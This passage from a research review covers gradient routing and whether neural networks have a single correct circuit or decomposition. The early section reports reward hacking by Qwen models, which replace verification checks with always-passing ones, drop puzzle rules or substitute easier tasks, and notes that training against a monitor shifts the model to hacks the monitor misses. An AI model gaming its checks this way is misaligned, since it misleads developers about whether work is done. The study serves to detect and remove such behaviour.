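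To remove a skill, Cloud and colleagues add new units to a model, route the unwanted material to them during training and delete the units afterwards. They tested this by trying to remove the ability to write about forests and trees from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The deletion damaged the model, but training it briefly on other stories repaired the damage. When only some of the unwanted stories were labelled, the method worked better than every alternative they tried, including training without the labelled stories. They also applied it to a model with 0.7 billion parameters.

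Later projects have applied gradient routing to larger models. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* that Shilov and colleagues studied it in 2025 for unlearning and for handling training data with unreliable labels. Ward and colleagues target reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted.

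The method freezes an existing model and adds two sets of new units, one to keep and one to delete. When a monitor flags an attempt as a hack, that attempt updates only the units to be deleted, at double strength. All other attempts update both sets. The monitor never changes the reward, so the model gains nothing by learning to fool the monitor.

In one experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return its answer and the code that checked it. It could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, removing one of the rules, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor could detect only the first of these hacks. When the researchers penalised detected hacks, the model stopped replacing the check but removed a rule in about 26 percent of attempts. With routing, it replaced the check in up to 38 percent of attempts before the deletion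 and almost never hacked afterwards. Its success rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before this training on a version of the task that did not allow hacking.

A control used the same two sets of units but let both learn from every attempt. After the researchers deleted one set, the model still hacked about 22 percent of the time. Adding spare units and then deleting them was therefore not enough to remove the behaviour, and ordinary training had not confined it to those units.

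The puzzle experiment does not test whether the deleted units could also absorb hacks that the monitor misses, because those hacks never became common during training. Ward and colleagues think this was because the model could already earn the reward by replacing the check. They got better evidence by training Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of programming attempts. Half of the attempts were hacks, and only a fifth of the hacks were labelled. When prompted to hack, the model trained with routing did so in none of 99 test tasks, compared with about 80 percent for a model trained without routing. The original model and a model trained only on the honest attempts each hacked in about 30 percent.

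That test used one training run per method, and most methods had similarly low rates when the prompt did not ask for hacks. It is also unclear how the deleted units learned unlabelled hacks. Shilov and colleagues had reported that gradient sizes differed clearly between the units to keep and the units to delete, but Ward and colleagues found no strong difference in their smaller experiments. Because unflagged attempts update both sets, part of a useful skill may also end up in the units to be deleted. Ward and colleagues often found that routing led to worse performance on the intended task than a simple penalty did.

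## Whether a network has only one correct division into parts

Developers who use gradient routing choose which weights will learn a skill, so they can reasonably call those weights the parameters for that skill. Researchers who study ordinary networks also write of "the parameters for X" or "the circuit for X", which suggests that each function has exactly one correct location. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, know of no work on circuits that states this assumption outright, but they list several papers that write of discovering "the circuit" for a task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, point out that common tests of circuit-finding methods also depend on this assumption. Some benchmarks score a method by how closely its circuit matches one that the designers built in, and others reward the smallest circuit that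 does the task.

The principle that each role belongs to an identifiable set of parameters can hold even if a network has more than one correct division into parts. A role might belong to two sets, or the network might divide into roles in more than one way.

### Two divisions of one matrix

The identity matrix, [[1, 0], [0, 1]], returns every input unchanged. It is the sum of two single weights:

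[[1, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 1]].

It is also the sum of two parts that each have a value in all four positions:

[[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]] and [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]].

These are component A from the four-weight network and half of component B. All the parts have rank one, and in both divisions they sum exactly to the network's weights. The divisions differ in how many parts the network needs on a given input.

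| Input | Single weights needed | Spread-out parts needed |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a fraction p of the inputs are (1, 0) or (0, 1) and the rest are (1, 1) or (1, −1). On average, each input uses 2 − p single weights or 1 + p spread-out parts. The single weights give the shorter description when p is above one half, the spread-out parts when it is below, and the two tie at one half. Any other pair of perpendicular directions also gives an exact division, so there are infinitely many. If the inputs pointed evenly in all directions, no division would be better than the others.

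Cao and colleagues point out that the weights alone do not show which division describes the mechanisms a model uses, so their method also draws on its activations. Two researchers who study the same network on different kinds of text could therefore divide it differently and both be correct.

These two divisions are compatible. Both add up to the same matrix, so one can use either to calculate the effect of any change to the weights. A contradiction arises only if someone claims that one of them is the only correct division.

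### Searching every circuit in a small network

Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations that conflict. They trained tiny networks on logic problems so that they could search each network exhaustively. Their first example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

They searched it in two ways. In the first, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept the ones that still got every answer right. They then tried to label each unit in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 consistent sets of labels each, or 45,543 explanations in all.

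In the second approach, Méloux and colleagues started with a formula for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both", and looked for units that hold its intermediate values. To test a unit, they saved its activation on one input and inserted it while the network processed another. If the unit holds the value of "A or B", this swap should change the network's output exactly as swapping that value changes the formula's output. The share of swaps on which the network and formula agree is called interchange intervention accuracy. They tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, including matches for both.

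The totals make some of these alternatives seem more alarming than they are. Adding a connection that makes no difference can often turn one perfect circuit into another. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar point about circuits in general. The labels can also differ merely because of where one draws the line between "on" and "off". In another network that Méloux and colleagues describe, one circuit has 24 sets of labels. In half of them, a certain unit is labeled as detecting whether at least one input is off, and in the other half, whether both are. The unit's activation with one input on lies between its activations with none on and with both on, so it would be more accurate to say that it registers how many are on.

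In the same network, two different units match the value of "A or B". Méloux and colleagues count the explanations based on these units as incompatible because they put the algorithm in different places. But the explanations conflict only if the value is assumed to have a single location. If both units carry the value, one explanation can include both.

Even so, as the number of units in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with formulas. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. A network that told handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

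### Alternative circuits in language models

Chen and colleagues argue that language models also have many circuits for one task. They used the same task as Cao and colleagues, in which GPT-2 chooses between two names. They learned masks over the connections between the model's attention heads and feed-forward layers, and penalised each new mask for reusing connections kept by an earlier one. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of the connections in either circuit.

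The circuits shared twice as many connections as expected by chance, even though the search had penalised overlap. The proportions Chen and colleagues report imply that the model has about 32,500 such connections, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the overlap as close to chance.

A core also appeared when Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times. Of the 7,382 connections that were in at least one of the 20 circuits, only 11 were in all of them, but 20 random circuits of the same size would almost certainly have no connection common to all. Those 11 connections alone could do the task with over 90 percent accuracy, and three of them alone with 86.7 percent. Removing these three from the circuits that contained them lowered average accuracy to 52.3 percent, about the level of guessing. When they excluded all three from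 the search, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80 percent.

They nevertheless deny that the three connections are essential. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher. When they treated the task's two word orders as separate tasks, they also found good circuits for each that contained none of the three. But removing any two of the three from the full model cut accuracy to about 31 percent. For the task as a whole, the results suggest that many different sets of connections can be combined with a small shared core.

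The alternative circuits may also be products of the search. Chen and colleagues attribute them to the number of possible circuits, which grows so fast with a model's size that different sets of connections inevitably add up to nearly the same output. If so, a circuit could match the model's answers because its contributions happen to add up correctly when everything else is set to zero, rather than because the model uses it as a separate mechanism.

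Others have found alternatives in language models too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that they persist in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and compares them with degeneracy in biology, where different structures perform the same function. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of chosen groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident, perhaps because more groups of neurons can change an uncertain answer.

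### Matching almost any algorithm to a network

Méloux and colleagues looked for an algorithm's values in the activations of ordinary units. But a value may be spread over many units, so researchers often first apply a map, a function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap one of these coordinates between inputs and convert the result back into activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under five assumptions, if the map can be any reversible function, one can match any algorithm that solves a task to any network that solves it, with perfect interchange accuracy.

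The assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed and that the network does the task correctly. Every layer must also keep enough information to tell any two inputs apart and have states leading to each possible output. Finally, the network must have enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The proof relies on how freely such a map can be chosen. Suppose a researcher claims that a layer holds some variable z. Since every input puts the layer in a different state, she can write a table that translates each state into two things, the value z should have and a tag that identifies the input. To test her claim, she combines the value from one input with the tag from another. If no input produces this combination, she can translate it back into any unused state, including one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The claim then passes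 the test only because of how she wrote the table.

Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible non-linear maps on language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, using the task of choosing the right name. The algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, yet the maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size before training, when their weights were random. The untrained models could not do the task, so the proof does not cover them, and the maps must have supplied what the models lacked, much as a mask can build a new function out of random weights.

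In practice, flexible maps sometimes failed. On a problem that required comparing two pairs of inputs, even the non-linear maps achieved only about 50 percent accuracy for one algorithm, probably because they were still not flexible enough. Accuracy was also low when Sutter and colleagues trained maps on sentences with some names and tested them on sentences with different names. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general way to read their order.

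### Decompositions from different random seeds

Researchers can also check whether a method gives the same result twice. Comparing its results on separately trained networks doesn't test this, because the networks may do the task differently. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studied 30 recurrent networks that all perfectly tracked whether a sequence had contained an odd or even number of ones. The smallest set of units that carried this information nearly all the time had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen networks and four units in one network.

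Bushnaq and colleagues compared adversarial decompositions, trained from different random seeds, of the same language model. They matched each vector in one decomposition with the most similar vector in the other, scoring similarity as 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, and then averaged the scores of these best matches.

| What they compared | Before training | After training |
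|---|---|---|
| U, which sets a subcomponent's effect | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| V, which sets when it is active | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| The whole subcomponent, UVᵀ | 0.01 | 0.28 |

Agreement is far above its starting level but well short of complete. The last row is lower than the others because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their vectors, and 0.48 × 0.52 is about 0.25. Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's output agreed much better, at 0.81, but those trained on the model's final output scored 0.44.

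An average score of 0.28 could mean that about a quarter of the subcomponents matched exactly and the rest hardly at all, or that every subcomponent matched weakly. In the first case, researchers could trust the subcomponents that kept reappearing.

Low agreement also doesn't show that either decomposition is wrong. Both divisions of the identity matrix are exact, but each single weight has a similarity of only 0.5 to either spread-out part. If a model passes information through several dimensions without favouring any direction, runs with different seeds may divide the same mechanism along different directions. Merging the pieces should remove such disagreements, since both divisions add up to the same identity matrix. Merging subcomponents into larger components raised agreement only to 0.32, but Bushnaq and colleagues had not tuned their merging procedure carefully.

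They doubt that a single correct decomposition exists. Training may succeed partly because a network has many good solutions to find, and they think there may also be a range of equally good decompositions. They care more about whether the parts are faithful to the network's mechanisms than about agreement between seeds. High agreement is not enough, because a method that always returned the same arbitrary division would score 1.

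### The costs of each response

If several explanations pass a test, researchers could choose the simplest. Méloux and colleagues found that this did not narrow the choice to one explanation in their networks, and they ask whether one should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* does not require circuits to be as small as possible, because finding the smallest is computationally intractable. The choice is also harder because there is no general measure of simplicity, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge.

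Choosing the smallest circuit can also give a false answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network in which two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does B. The two circuits are equally simple, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either one, and each omits a path that the network uses. The paper shows that testing changes to single units removes the ambiguity. Setting A to 0 when the input is 1 makes the circuit with only A output 0, but the real network still outputs 1. The circuit with only B fails in the same way when B is set to 0. Only the larger circuit, with both units, predicts every result.

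Another response is to restrict the maps, usually to linear ones. In the model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible maps were nearly perfect throughout training. Sutter and colleagues therefore leaned towards linear maps, but could not justify the preference formally. Restricting the maps also requires researchers to assume in advance how a network stores information, and some networks appear to store some of it non-linearly. Nor would a restriction to linear maps settle how to divide the identity matrix, because both divisions are linear.

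Researchers can also require an explanation to hold for new inputs and new interventions. This would reject the maps that worked only for familiar names, as well as circuits that leave out a working path. But as with adversarial decomposition, no one can test every case, and too strict a test may reject useful descriptions. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest basing the standard on the changes that people would realistically want to make to a model. That seems sensible, but an explanation good enough for one purpose may then fail for another. Both divisions of the identity matrix would pass even a perfect test of this kind.

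The remaining option is to accept several divisions and choose among them by purpose. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, which has two formulations that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. For example, a researcher can use the spread-out parts of the identity matrix to edit the response to (1, 1), or the single weights to edit the response to (1, 0).

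Accepting several explanations as equally valid is dangerous when they are not equivalent. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which examines explanations used as formal evidence about a model, finds that the evidence changes with analytic choices that are each defensible, and that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. Two auditors could therefore study the same model competently and submit circuits that do different things. Treating both circuits as equally valid would hide a disagreement that further tests might resolve.

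McCloskey's demand helps separate the harmless cases from the harmful ones. On the reconstruction given earlier, he wanted a theory to specify a procedure and to distinguish the features of the mechanism that matter from those that don't. Both divisions of the identity matrix can meet this demand at once, because they describe the same procedure in different terms and agree about the effect of every change. The two networks that compute XOR, one by subtracting and the other by adding, give identical answers, but they could not both be the theory of how one person does the task. If two explanations of a trained network describe different procedures in this way, a researcher who accepts both has not yet explained why the network succeeds. But she can test them by changing a part of the network for which they predict different results, which McCloskey's psychologists could not easily do with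 a person.
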